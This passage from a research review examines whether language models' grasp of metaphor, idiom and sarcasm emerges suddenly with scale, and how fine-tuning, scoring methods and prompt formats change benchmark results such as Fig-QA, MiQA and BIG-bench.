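| Metaphor boolean | Decide whether a paraphrase of a metaphor is right | PaLM, 62 billion |
| Metaphor understanding | Match metaphors with their meanings | PaLM, 62 billion |
| Identify odd metaphor | Find the metaphor that does not belong | PaLM, 540 billion |
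| Snarks | Pick the sarcastic sentence of two | PaLM, 540 billion |
| English proverbs | Find the proverb that fits a story | PaLM, 540 billion |
| English-Russian proverbs | Match proverbs across the two languages | PaLM, 540 billion |

The list shows no single size at which models begin to handle figurative language. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM 62B scored above chance on both metaphor tasks, while GPT-3 Davinci, with nearly three times as many parameters, stayed near chance. On MiQA, however, Davinci scored 89.3% and PaLM 62B scored 53.7%. The two models took almost the same amount of computation to train (3.1 × 10^23 operations for Davinci and 2.9 × 10^23 for PaLM 62B), so computation does not explain either result.

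Wei and colleagues suggest that better training text and a different design may have helped PaLM on BIG-bench. Instruction tuning might explain part of Davinci's lead on MiQA. OpenAI was selling instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 by 2022, and Comșa and colleagues give only the model names, so the two tests may not have used the same Davinci.

Similar tasks also followed different patterns. Scores for matching Swedish proverbs to German ones rose smoothly with model size, while the Swahili and Russian versions counted as emergent. On a test of Persian idioms, models scored above chance, but larger ones did no better than smaller ones. The two researchers had to use judgment in sorting the tasks because "near chance" has no exact boundary, but they labeled a task emergent only when both were confident.

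### Wide steps and small question sets

An apparent jump in accuracy between two neighboring model sizes can be a steady climb if the sizes are far apart. Davinci has about 26 times as many parameters as Curie. If accuracy on MiQA's "implies" questions rose at a constant rate with the logarithm of parameter count, it would gain about 27 points per tenfold increase in parameters and reach 70% at roughly 34 billion. The study tested no GPT-3 model near that size, so its results are consistent with both a steady climb and a sudden leap anywhere between Curie and Davinci.

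The PaLM results are somewhat better evidence that improvement speeds up with size. Without examples in the prompt, accuracy was flat from 8 to 62 billion parameters, then rose 36 points by 540 billion. The two increases in size are similar (roughly eightfold and ninefold), so the curve must steepen after 62 billion. Three points are too few to locate the bend or show how sharp it is, and with five examples, accuracy had already begun to improve by 62 billion.

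LaMDA has the most closely spaced sizes, with 13 models from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters. The two tasks in the table that appeared at its largest size did so within a single doubling, from 69 to 137 billion, which looks much more abrupt. However, the larger model was also trained on 2.3 times as much text, using 4.6 times as much computation, so the two models differed in more than parameter count.

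Small question sets also make gradual improvement hard to detect. With 150 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about eight points either way, so PaLM 8B could have scored 54% by guessing or because it had begun to learn. Reducing the margin to four points would take about 600 questions. The gap between 54% and 90% is far too large to be chance, but a slow rise among the smaller models would not show up. One BIG-bench task that Wei and colleagues studied, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so each answer changes the score by about three points.

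### How accuracy can hide gradual change

The best-known challenge to emergence came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that a model can improve smoothly while its score jumps, because some scoring rules give no credit for partial improvement. Their mathematical example starts from the pattern that prediction loss tends to fall smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. If the loss is (N/c)^α, with α negative, the probability of predicting one token correctly is

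p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all L tokens match. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, accuracy is p^L. With five tokens, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%. The smallest model looks incapable even though it gets half the tokens right.

Most of the tasks above involve a choice between options, where the distortion takes another form. The model scores one point if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. For example, on a two-option question about sarcasm, three models of increasing size might give the correct option a 0.42, 0.48 and 0.53 share of the probability. They would score 0, 0 and 1. If most questions in the test followed this pattern, accuracy would jump at the third model, even though the correct option's share rose slightly less than it had between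 the first two.

The Brier score avoids the cutoff. For two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the share given to the correct option, so lower is better. The three models would score 0.34, 0.27 and 0.22, a smooth improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on Wei's hand-labeled list of BIG-bench tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, one for exact matches and one for multiple choice. When they rescored LaMDA's answers to four tasks with the Brier score, the apparent jumps disappeared. One of the four was the Swahili-English proverb task. In a separate arithmetic experiment, they generated more test questions and found that even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance.

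They claim only that some reported emergent abilities are not genuine changes in the models, which is narrower than the title suggests. They do not deny that emergent abilities can exist. Google had not made PaLM available, so their experiment could not test the PaLM results on MiQA and most of the figurative tasks in BIG-bench.

Wei and colleagues had already looked for hidden progress in their 2022 paper. On six tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answer fell as the model grew, even while accuracy stayed near chance. On the three tasks with answer options, however, the loss on the wrong answers fell as well, and the probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at the size where accuracy rose. As they grew, the small models got better at predicting text that looked like an answer but not at choosing the correct one. On a metaphor test, such a model would learn that "I understand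 you" and "My eyes are working well" are both plausible English sentences, but not which one gives the meaning of "I see what you mean".

### Performance against training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied using the same distinction in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 data sets and plotted each score against the model's pretraining loss instead of its size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

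On eight of the data sets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of math problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. A loss of 2.2 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 11%. Du and colleagues therefore propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Size matters under this definition because larger models usually reach a lower loss, but a smaller model trained on more text can reach the same loss.

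Du and colleagues also checked the exam questions with the Brier score. It improved before the loss reached 2.2, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement does not show any ability to answer the questions. The score sums the squared errors over all four options. A model that always puts its full confidence in option A gets 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and the models reached that only after the loss fell below 2.2.

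The same objection applies to the sarcasm example. A coin flip between two options has a Brier score of 0.25, so the scores of 0.34 and 0.27 are both worse than guessing, despite the improvement. Du and colleagues reinterpreted the results on the four LaMDA tasks in this way and concluded that only the largest model had beaten chance. Their conclusion depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores, based on the low values on the proverb task.

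This is a strong reply to the claim that a smoother score always removes the jump, but it is weaker evidence about figurative language, because none of the 12 data sets tests it. In an appendix, Du and colleagues considered four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had counted as emergent. They excluded figure-of-speech detection, saying that its test set was too small and its results too variable, and found a threshold on the other three. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), lists the excluded task among BIG-bench's leading examples of a sudden breakthrough.

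Even past the thresholds that Du and colleagues found, scores climb gradually rather than jump. They disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues about whether small gains in probability before a threshold, while scores are still flat, count as learning the task.

Researchers still disagree about whether emergent abilities appear suddenly, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026). Berti and colleagues accept that continuous scores smooth out some jumps, but they point to other evidence of abrupt change, such as training runs that differ only in their random starting point, yet some succeed and others fail. They regard the shape of a benchmark curve as weak evidence either way and would rather look for a simple internal mechanism that explains the ability. Researchers have not yet done this for most of the abilities on Wei's list.

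### Smaller models in 2025

If a fixed number of parameters were necessary for interpreting metaphors, newer small models should still fail. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on five metaphor data sets, including 2,188 sentence pairs from Fig-QA's development set. The task was to decide whether a literal sentence followed from a figurative one. Without examples in the prompt, the smaller models scored close to chance and the larger ones did much better, a pattern similar to that in 2022.

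Better prompts changed the results. One prompt included a solved example of each answer, and another explained the steps of the task in detail. The researchers call the second chain-of-thought prompting, a term for asking a model to reason in steps, but they limited answers to five tokens, so the models could not write out any reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent on Fig-QA.

| Model | Parameters | Solved examples | Detailed instructions |
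|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 68.5 | 70.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 82.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 72.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 58.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.9 | 76.4 |

With detailed instructions, every small model scored well above chance and beat the 68.4% that Davinci, with at least around 20 times as many parameters, had reached when scored by likelihood. The comparison is loose because the scoring methods and sentences differ, but it is hard to reconcile with a threshold near 100 billion parameters. On Figurative-NLI, a set of metaphorical verbs closer to MiQA's familiar metaphors, Qwen 7B reached 90.9% and Mistral 7B 87.0% with solved examples.

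The larger Qwen and Gemma models still each beat their smaller counterparts by 13 points on Fig-QA. For Llama, the gap was 31 points with examples and 13 with detailed instructions, so changing the prompt removed more than half of the apparent effect of size. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so they are a less clean comparison than the other pairs.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri doubt that high scores reflect an emergent understanding of metaphor. Across the data sets, sentence length and the overlap in wording between the two sentences affected accuracy more than the presence of a metaphor did. This objection is weaker for Fig-QA, whose paired sentences guard against such shortcuts. Memorization is a more serious concern there, because the answers to the development set have been public since 2022.

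The researchers also had another model, Command R+, rewrite each figurative sentence in literal language. On Fig-QA with solved examples, this improved the small models' scores by only two to five points, which suggests that metaphor was not their main obstacle. The larger models did slightly worse, perhaps because some rewrites lost part of the meaning. Llama 8B scored 62.7% on the literal versions and Llama 70B scored 83.4%, so about two-thirds of the 31-point gap between them on the figurative versions remained. This suggests that much of the gain from size in such tests comes from a better general ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

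## Fine-tuning on figurative language

Solved examples in the prompt barely helped on Fig-QA, but fine-tuning raised every model's score. The larger GPT-3 models still did better than the smaller ones after fine-tuning, by a slightly wider margin than before. But RoBERTa, with about 350 million parameters, beat all of them.

### Fig-QA after training

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on two sets of comparisons but described the sets inconsistently. They list training sets of 200, 1,458 and 8,016 sentences, named S, M and L, yet label their two columns of results L and XL. Elsewhere they write that they trained all the models on the small set, and BERT and RoBERTa on the medium one.

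Fig-QA's XL training set is almost certainly the one with 8,016 examples, and the column headed L probably refers to the set of 1,458. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Fig-QA* names the training files S, M and XL, and its *fig-qa* data page lists about 9,670 training rows, which matches the sum of 200, 1,458 and 8,016. *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (2023) also gives 8,016 as the number of training metaphors for RoBERTa's best score.

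The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Parameters | After (probably) 1,458 sentences | After 8,016 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.117 billion | 54.80 | 62.65 |
| GPT-neo | 1.3 billion | 69.98 | 72.00 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.35 billion (estimate) | 69.17 | 73.56 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion (estimate) | 73.97 | 77.31 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion (estimate) | 79.04 | 81.94 |
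| BERT | 0.35 billion | 83.16 | 85.69 |
| RoBERTa | 0.35 billion | 89.22 | 90.32 |
| People, without training | | 94.42 | 94.42 |

Davinci is missing because fine-tuning it would have cost too much. The whole project had a computing budget of about $100.

Curie has 19 times as many parameters as Ada, or 1.28 tenfold increases. Without fine-tuning, accuracy rose 6.3 points from Ada to Curie, about 4.9 points per tenfold increase. After the larger fine-tuning, it rose 8.4 points, or 6.5 per tenfold increase. The rate after fine-tuning was steady, at 6.6 points from Ada to Babbage and 6.5 from Babbage to Curie, whereas the rate without fine-tuning halved from the first step to the second. Each score has a margin of error above two points, so the change from 4.9 to 6.5 could be chance. The safer conclusion is that fine-tuning did not remove the advantage of size within this family.

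The larger training set helped the smaller models most, adding 4.4 points for Ada, 3.3 for Babbage and 2.9 for Curie. This narrowed the gap between Ada and Curie from 9.9 points to 8.4. If the steady rate had continued, Davinci would have reached about 91%, roughly level with RoBERTa, which is about 500 times smaller.

### Why RoBERTa beat larger models

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders. They learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, while GPT models learn by predicting the next token. To fine-tune an encoder, researchers usually add a small output layer and train the whole network to choose a label.

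Liu and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa to choose the correct one of two paraphrases for each figurative sentence. They trained the GPT models only on the figurative sentence followed by its correct paraphrase. They call the comparison unfair for this reason and suggest that the difference in training may explain why BERT and RoBERTa did best.

In the invented meteor example, after the sentence about coal, the model gave "very bright" a probability of 0.054 and the correct "not bright at all" 0.046. Training on correct answers alone reduces the loss on the correct answer, which is −ln(0.046), or 3.08. Suppose the model learned from this training that a plain description of the meteor comes next, and both paraphrases became five times as probable. Their probabilities would be 0.27 and 0.23, and the loss would fall to 1.47, but the model would still choose the wrong paraphrase.

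Training on both answers instead reduces the negative logarithm of the correct answer's share. That share is 0.46 before and after the change, so the loss stays at 0.78. The loss falls only if the model moves probability from the wrong answer to the right one. The GPT models' training also rewards telling the paraphrases apart, since each is correct for one sentence of the pair, though less directly.

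The larger GPT model, GPT-3, benefited more from this weaker signal. Training cut the correlation between a paraphrase's probability after the figurative sentence and its probability alone from 0.74 to 0.42 for GPT-3, but only from 0.81 to 0.68 for GPT-2 and from 0.79 to 0.67 for GPT-neo.

After fine-tuning, RoBERTa got both sentences right in 80.4% of pairs, BERT in 70.6% and Curie in 50.0%, compared with 89.7% for people. Curie's pair score is inconsistent with its sentence score, as it was before fine-tuning. The sentence score implies that Curie got at least 58% of pairs right, though the true figure may still have been well below RoBERTa's.

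Fine-tuning improved Curie by 11 to 14 points on sentences about objects, appearances and social behavior, but by only 5 on sentences that depend on American culture. Liu and colleagues point out that cultural references have little in common, so training on one helps little with another. The 5-point figure is imprecise because only about 190 test sentences are cultural.

Curie's remaining errors also differed from people's. It interpreted "The ball is a big red sun" as meaning that the ball is small, while people's errors mostly involved rare words and unfamiliar references. Curie got 13 of the 64 sentences that people missed wrong, no more than the 12 or 13 expected by chance from its overall error rate.

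### Training on sentence inference

A small model can improve at understanding metaphors without training on them. Comșa and colleagues tested three sizes of DeBERTa, an encoder, on the familiar metaphors in MiQA. The models had trained on two large collections of sentence pairs, learning to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They had not trained on MiQA, which the researchers considered too small for fine-tuning.

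| Model | Parameters | "Implies" | "Implied-by" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa small | 44 million | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| DeBERTa base | 86 million | 82.7% | 70.7% |
| DeBERTa large | 304 million | 80.0% | 76.7% |

PaLM 62B, with about 200 times as many parameters as the largest DeBERTa, scored 53.7% and 53.0% without examples. On "implied-by" questions, the largest DeBERTa beat PaLM 540B, which scored 71.3% without examples. The researchers tried several ways of turning DeBERTa's output into a choice and reported the best, which may slightly inflate its scores.

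Among the DeBERTa models, size made little difference. The average over both question types rose from 76.0% to 78.4% as parameters increased sevenfold, which is well within the margin of error for 300 questions. All three models still did far better than chance, so models this small could store enough about phrases like "seeing" a point or "solid" plans to answer most of the questions. PaLM 62B had almost certainly read much more text containing such phrases, so its score was probably lowered by the question format, which DeBERTa avoids by taking a pair of sentences directly.

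The same kind of training helped less with new comparisons. After training on sentence inference, RoBERTa scored 66.3% on Fig-QA when Liu and colleagues made it choose between the two paraphrases. It needed training on Fig-QA itself to pass 80%.

### Detecting idioms and metaphors

Detection tests require a model to decide whether a phrase is figurative in a given sentence, but not to interpret it. Small fine-tuned models have often beaten large general ones on these tests. In *Sign of the Times*, Phelps, Pickard and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of model on three sets of idioms.

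In SemEval 2022 Task 2a, the model labels each use of a compound such as "eager beaver" or "sugar daddy" as literal or idiomatic, with data in English, Brazilian Portuguese and Galician. MAGPIE has the same task for English expressions, with 4,840 test sentences. The FLUTE task is closer to interpretation, since the model decides whether a sentence containing an idiom agrees or conflicts with a literal sentence.

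The scores are macro-averaged F1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, recall is the share of true cases it finds, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro average is the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels. Suppose half the sentences are idiomatic and a model always answers "idiomatic". Its precision on that label is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. Its F1 on "literal" is 0, so the macro average is 0.333.

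| Model | Parameters | SemEval | FLUTE idioms | MAGPIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | 0.08 billion | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.203 |
| Flan-T5 Base | 0.25 billion | 0.390 | 0.764 | 0.213 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.78 billion | 0.424 | 0.872 | 0.290 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 3 billion | 0.452 | 0.956 | 0.456 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 11 billion | 0.514 | 0.940 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4 | not published | 0.636 | 0.936 | 0.896 |
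| Best fine-tuned system | | 0.890 | 0.952 | 0.955 |

The general models were tested without examples in the prompt. Scores rose with size in the Flan-T5 family, except for one small dip on FLUTE, and Llama 2 did better at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion on all three sets. But fine-tuned encoders much smaller than GPT-4 outscored it by 0.25 on SemEval and 0.06 on MAGPIE.

Flan-T5 XL slightly beat the best fine-tuned system on FLUTE, but Google had already instruction-tuned the Flan-T5 models on more than 1,000 tasks, several of which, like FLUTE, involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. Phelps and colleagues suggest that a model could use this training to answer FLUTE's questions without having learned the idiom.

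Adding solved examples to the prompt can also let a smaller model outscore a larger one. On SemEval, the smallest Flan-T5's score rose from 0.333 to 0.821 when the prompt included labeled uses of the same expression. This was the highest score of any prompted model in the study, ahead of the 11-billion-parameter version's 0.805. Phelps and colleagues suspect that the small model exploited a pattern in the data, such as giving each expression a single label. It scored very low on the other two datasets, so real skill with idioms is unlikely.

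Fine-tuning had a smaller lead over prompting in a comparison on longer texts. Fuoli, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Metaphor identification using large language models*, asked ten models to mark every metaphor in 94 film reviews that people had annotated. They fine-tuned those models that supported it on 80% of the reviews and tested them on the rest. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, from OpenAI, scored highest, with a median F1 of 0.79. The best prompted model, OpenAI's o3, reached 0.76 when given a few examples and explanations.

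In Fuoli and colleagues' study, fine-tuning helped the large models more. It added 0.15 to GPT-4.1's score and 0.02 to Llama 3.1 8B's, compared with letting each model consult the researchers' coding manual. The researchers could not isolate the effect of size, however, because OpenAI does not publish its parameter counts and the two models differ in many other ways. The mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini also beat the full GPT-4.1.

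### Image metaphors in 2026

In *MetaphorStar*, Zhang, Niu and Li (2026) tested the stronger claim that a model must be trained on the task for its size to help. They used images with an implied meaning, such as cartoons, memes and posters. For example, a picture of a person at a fork in the road may stand for a decision. They trained each of three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that takes images as well as text, on 984 true-false statements about 100 images.

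They used reinforcement learning. The model writes five answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward r, half for being correct and half for following the required format. The training signal for an answer is its advantage over the other four:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If two of five well-formatted answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of about +1.2 and the wrong ones about −0.8, so training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all five are right, the model learns nothing from the question because every reward equals the mean.

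The table gives scores before and after this training. Each test used 50 images. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the open answers, and higher is better.

| Parameters | True-false | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 20% → 62% | 48% → 64% | 2.44 → 3.06 |
| 7 billion | 28% → 70% | 46% → 74% | 2.34 → 3.22 |
| 32 billion | 56% → 74% | 62% → 78% | 3.08 → 3.94 |

After fine-tuning, scores rose with every increase in model size on all three tests. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 3-billion-parameter one on two of the tests, and a 72-billion-parameter version without fine-tuning scored only 1.56 on open answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their training is crucial for benefiting from larger model size.

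That conclusion is too strong. The dip on multiple choice is two points, or one image out of 50, and before fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model clearly beat both smaller ones on every test. Fine-tuning widened the gap between the smallest and largest models from 0.64 to 0.88 on open answers, left it at 14 points on multiple choice, and narrowed it from 36 points to 12 on the true-false test.

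The true-false scores also need care, since some fall far below the 50% expected from guessing. All the scores are multiples of 2%, so they probably count the images for which every answer was right, with about ten answers per image. A model that got 95% of its answers right would then score about 60%. Much of the jump from 20% to 62% could therefore come from a rise of about ten points in accuracy on single statements.

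The open-answer scores are the strongest support for the claim about scale, but they come from GPT-4o, a judge that Zhang and colleagues distrust. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate written explanations and then applied reinforcement learning, its open answers scored 3.66, compared with 3.22 for reinforcement learning alone. But its multiple-choice accuracy was 28%, down from 46% before fine-tuning. They concluded that GPT-4o had rated long-winded answers as thoughtful. The same bias could affect comparisons between model sizes if larger models write longer answers.

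More training data also made up for fewer parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 13,607 statements scored 84% on the true-false test, ten points above the 32-billion-parameter model trained on 984. This comparison does not show how the larger model would perform with the larger training set.

### What a fine-tuned score leaves open

A fine-tuned model's score depends on what it learned from both pretraining and the task examples. The examples sometimes add little. For example, fine-tuning on the smaller Fig-QA training set raised GPT-2's score by less than a point. But a high score after fine-tuning does not show that the model could interpret figurative language beforehand, or that it would be able to interpret expressions unlike those in the training set.

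SemEval measures part of this problem with two tests, one on compounds that appear in the training data and one on compounds that do not. A standard fine-tuned encoder scored 0.865 on the first and 0.654 on the second. In *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026), a fine-tuned detector of metaphorical verbs scored 0.817 on verbs in its training data and 0.671 on new ones. It scored 0.681 when the new verbs were hidden, so it was relying on the surrounding words and gaining nothing from the verbs.

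Fine-tuned metaphor detectors can do well on some data sets without the full sentence. Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*, hid either the possible metaphor or its context, and the detectors still performed almost as well as models given both. The researchers attribute this to bias from the way the data sets were built. Data sets sampled carefully from ordinary text did not have this bias and were harder.

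Labels can cause the same problem with sarcasm. *Small Wins Big* (Majumder and Sen, 2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to detect sarcastic headlines in a mixture of Hindi and English. DistilBERT scored 84%, while four prompted general models scored between 50% and 62%. But all the sarcastic headlines came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and the others came from HuffPost. DistilBERT was trained on 18,760 English headlines from the same two outlets and could have learned their house styles, while the general models saw at most a few examples in the prompt. Its score may therefore reflect how well it recognizes The Onion's style rather than sarcasm.

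Fine-tuning that improves classification does not always improve interpretation. On a set of Bangla memes in *BanglaMemeX* (2026), fine-tuning raised the average classification score of Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, to 73.4, just above the 73.0 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 without fine-tuning. But fine-tuning often lowered the models' scores for explaining the memes' metaphors.

Fine-tuning on one kind of figurative language also transfers poorly to others. Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on up to 1,000 Arabic texts. Training on explanations of poems raised accuracy on Egyptian idioms by 2.3 points on average. Training on proverbs raised it by 1.8, which could be chance. The differences between models before fine-tuning were much larger than these gains. ALLaM, a 7-billion-parameter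 model built for Arabic, got 84% of the idioms right, and the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B got 60%. Fine-tuning raised Llama's score by at most 8 points, a third of that gap.

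## How the way of asking changes the score

Changing the way a model is asked can raise its score as much as fine-tuning does, without changing the model. Owers and colleagues tested the same Llama models on the same Fig-QA items using likelihood scoring and question-answer scoring. The largest model matched human performance only under question-answer scoring.

### One item, two scores

One Fig-QA item pairs the sentence "Her word had the strength of titanium" with two paraphrases, "Her promises can be believed" and "Her promises cannot be trusted".

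Likelihood scoring places each paraphrase after the titanium sentence and a linking phrase such as "In other words", then compares the average probability per token that the model assigns to each paraphrase. The model never receives both paraphrases in the same input.

For question-answer scoring, the tester uses a single prompt to ask whether sentence A or sentence B better describes the meaning of the titanium sentence. The prompt lists both paraphrases and ends just before the answer letter, so the model only has to supply "A" or "B".

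For OpenAI's models, Owers and colleagues recorded the letter the model produced. The Llama models gave rambling answers and almost always chose A, so the researchers instead compared the probabilities those models assigned to the two letters. The probability of a letter, unlike that of a paraphrase, does not depend on how common the paraphrase's wording is. The researchers also swapped the order of the paraphrases in every other pair of items, so a model that always chose A would score 50%.

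Under likelihood scoring with a linking phrase, Llama 3.1 405B scored 74.1%. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 all scored between 70.4% and 70.6%, so the two later releases barely changed the score. With question-answer scoring, neither Llama 3.1 405B nor GPT-4o differed significantly from people, who scored 94.6% on the 1,146 test items. A test with this many items could miss a gap of about one percentage point.

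The gap between the model and people depends on the scoring method. Llama 3.1 405B trails people by about 20 points under likelihood scoring but has caught up with them under question-answer scoring. Question-answer scoring is closer to what the human volunteers did, because they also saw both paraphrases before choosing. Fig-QA has no human score for the task used in likelihood scoring.

Owers and colleagues argue that question-answer scoring is still further from real use. People don't usually give a chatbot two interpretations of a figurative sentence to choose from. Seeing the options also makes the task easier. For the titanium sentence, the model only has to decide whether strength is good or bad in a promise, without having to come up with the idea of trust.

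The argument is a good reason not to treat 94% on Fig-QA as proof of human-level interpretation, but the likelihood score is no better as a measure of everyday use, because chatbots don't rank two sentences that someone else wrote. The likelihood score also probably understates what the model can interpret, since adding a linking phrase raised the Llama scores by five to seven points, although "In other words" adds no information about what a metaphor means. Free answers, like the continuations that Liu and colleagues collected from GPT-3 Davinci, are closer to everyday use, but people have to grade them.

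### Small models and hard questions

Question formats can also distort comparisons between model sizes. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) drew on the idea from child psychology that a child may know something and still fail a test of it because the question is confusing. They suspected that small models have the same problem.

Hu and Frank tested 13 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. For grammar, they checked whether a model gave "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "chairs". Then they showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. The models generally did better when their probabilities were compared directly, and the difference tended to be largest in small models. It narrowed significantly with size on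 three of the four abilities tested, though not in every model family.

None of those abilities involved figurative language, and the Llama models showed the reverse on Fig-QA, where question-answer scoring gave higher scores. The results are compatible. The two grammar sentences differ by one word, so comparing their probabilities mainly tests grammar. Fig-QA's paraphrases often differ in several words, so their probabilities also reflect how common the wording is. The Llama 3 models were also at least as large as the largest that Hu and Frank tested, and at that size an explicit question lowers a model's score only slightly.

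Question-answer scoring therefore probably overstates how much interpretation improves with model size, while likelihood scoring probably understates it.

### Similes that deny a quality

"This is as fun as stubbing your toe" means that something is no fun at all. Owers and colleagues labeled 1,649 similes in Fig-QA's training items that deny a quality in this way, and 1,653 that strengthen one, such as "as fun as a bowl of nachos". With question-answer scoring, every model except Llama 3.1 405B did significantly worse on the similes that deny a quality. All the models did well on the strengthening similes, so they differed mostly on the denying ones. Llama 3.1 405B was the largest model of known size, which suggests that more parameters help with denying similes, but the evidence comes from only one model.

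People did about as well on denying similes (93.4%) as on strengthening ones (94.0%). On the same test items, only GPT-4o mini had a statistically significant drop. The test set has only 334 similes of the two kinds, so a modest difference could easily go undetected.

Likelihood scoring reversed the result. The Llama models did better on similes that deny a quality than on similes that strengthen one, mainly when the paraphrase contained "not". They did less well when the paraphrase used an opposite, such as "vicious" for a woman as gentle as a shark. The researchers suggest that the training data contained many ironic similes.

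Averaging over tokens may also contribute. In "not fun at all", "all" is nearly certain after "at", which raises the average for the whole phrase whatever simile came before it. A bias toward such phrases would raise scores on denials and lower them on strengthening similes. This bias cannot fully explain the pattern, which also appeared with paraphrases that leave out "at all".

Owers and colleagues wrote literal paraphrases as a control to find out whether negation alone was the problem. They replaced each simile in 128 pairs with a literal statement, making 256 sentences. "This is as fun as stubbing your toe" became "This is boring", with the options "It's fun" and "It's not fun". Every model did at least as well on the literal sentences as on the originals, under both scoring methods. With question-answer scoring, accuracy was high on literal sentences of both kinds and on strengthening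 similes, and lower only on similes that deny a quality.

The researchers conclude that the combination of negation and figurative language causes difficulty. The control set supports this, but the literal items are also easier because their paraphrases are simpler and a model can answer many of them by linking near-synonyms such as "entertaining" and "fun". Each of the four groups has only 128 sentences, so a score near 90% has a margin of error of about five points.

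Other features of the sentences mattered less. The concreteness of the subject made no significant difference under question-answer scoring, and the models did only slightly better on present-tense sentences than on past-tense ones.

### Step-by-step prompting

A tester can also ask the model to reason before it answers. Prystawski, Thibodeau and colleagues tried this on 150 metaphors with two sizes of GPT-3 in *Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models* (2022). The model chose among four paraphrases of each metaphor, scored from 4 points for the best to 1 for the worst, so guessing would average 2.5. For "A bagpipe is a newborn baby", the best paraphrase was that a bagpipe is loud and the worst was that it is quiet.

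Every prompt began with ten solved examples. In some versions, each example included reasoning based on psychological theories of metaphor, such as naming the question the speaker is answering ("How does a bagpipe sound?"). The table gives average points.

| Reasoning in the examples | Curie | Davinci |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 3.71 |
| The question the speaker is answering | 2.76 | 3.74 |
| The property the two things share | 2.72 | 3.68 |
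| Only the subject and what it is compared to | 2.63 | 3.84 |
| A true but irrelevant fact | 2.55 | 3.58 |

Curie scored at chance without reasoning and slightly above chance with it. Davinci was already near the top of the scale, so it had little room to improve. Naming the speaker's question narrowed the gap between the two models from 1.22 points to 0.98. Curie's reasoning was often sensible even when its choice was wrong. For "Love is a flower", it wrote that a flower is beautiful but chose "Love is an emotion" over an option saying that love is beautiful and grows.

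Davinci did better on metaphors that people rated as familiar, but this effect was no longer significant when the examples included reasoning. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make the model depend less on prior exposure to a metaphor. The evidence is weak because the effect was also absent when the examples contained only irrelevant facts.

Four years later, the benefit was still small. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models on implied meaning in English and Chinese. The table shows the English results, in percent, for the six Llama and Qwen3 models. The metaphor and irony scores come from direct questions, and the last two columns average all eleven tasks, including jokes and deception.

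| Model | Parameters | Metaphor | Irony | All tasks, direct | All tasks, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 45.0 | 50.7 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 65.0 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 78.3 | 65.3 | 66.8 | 67.4 |
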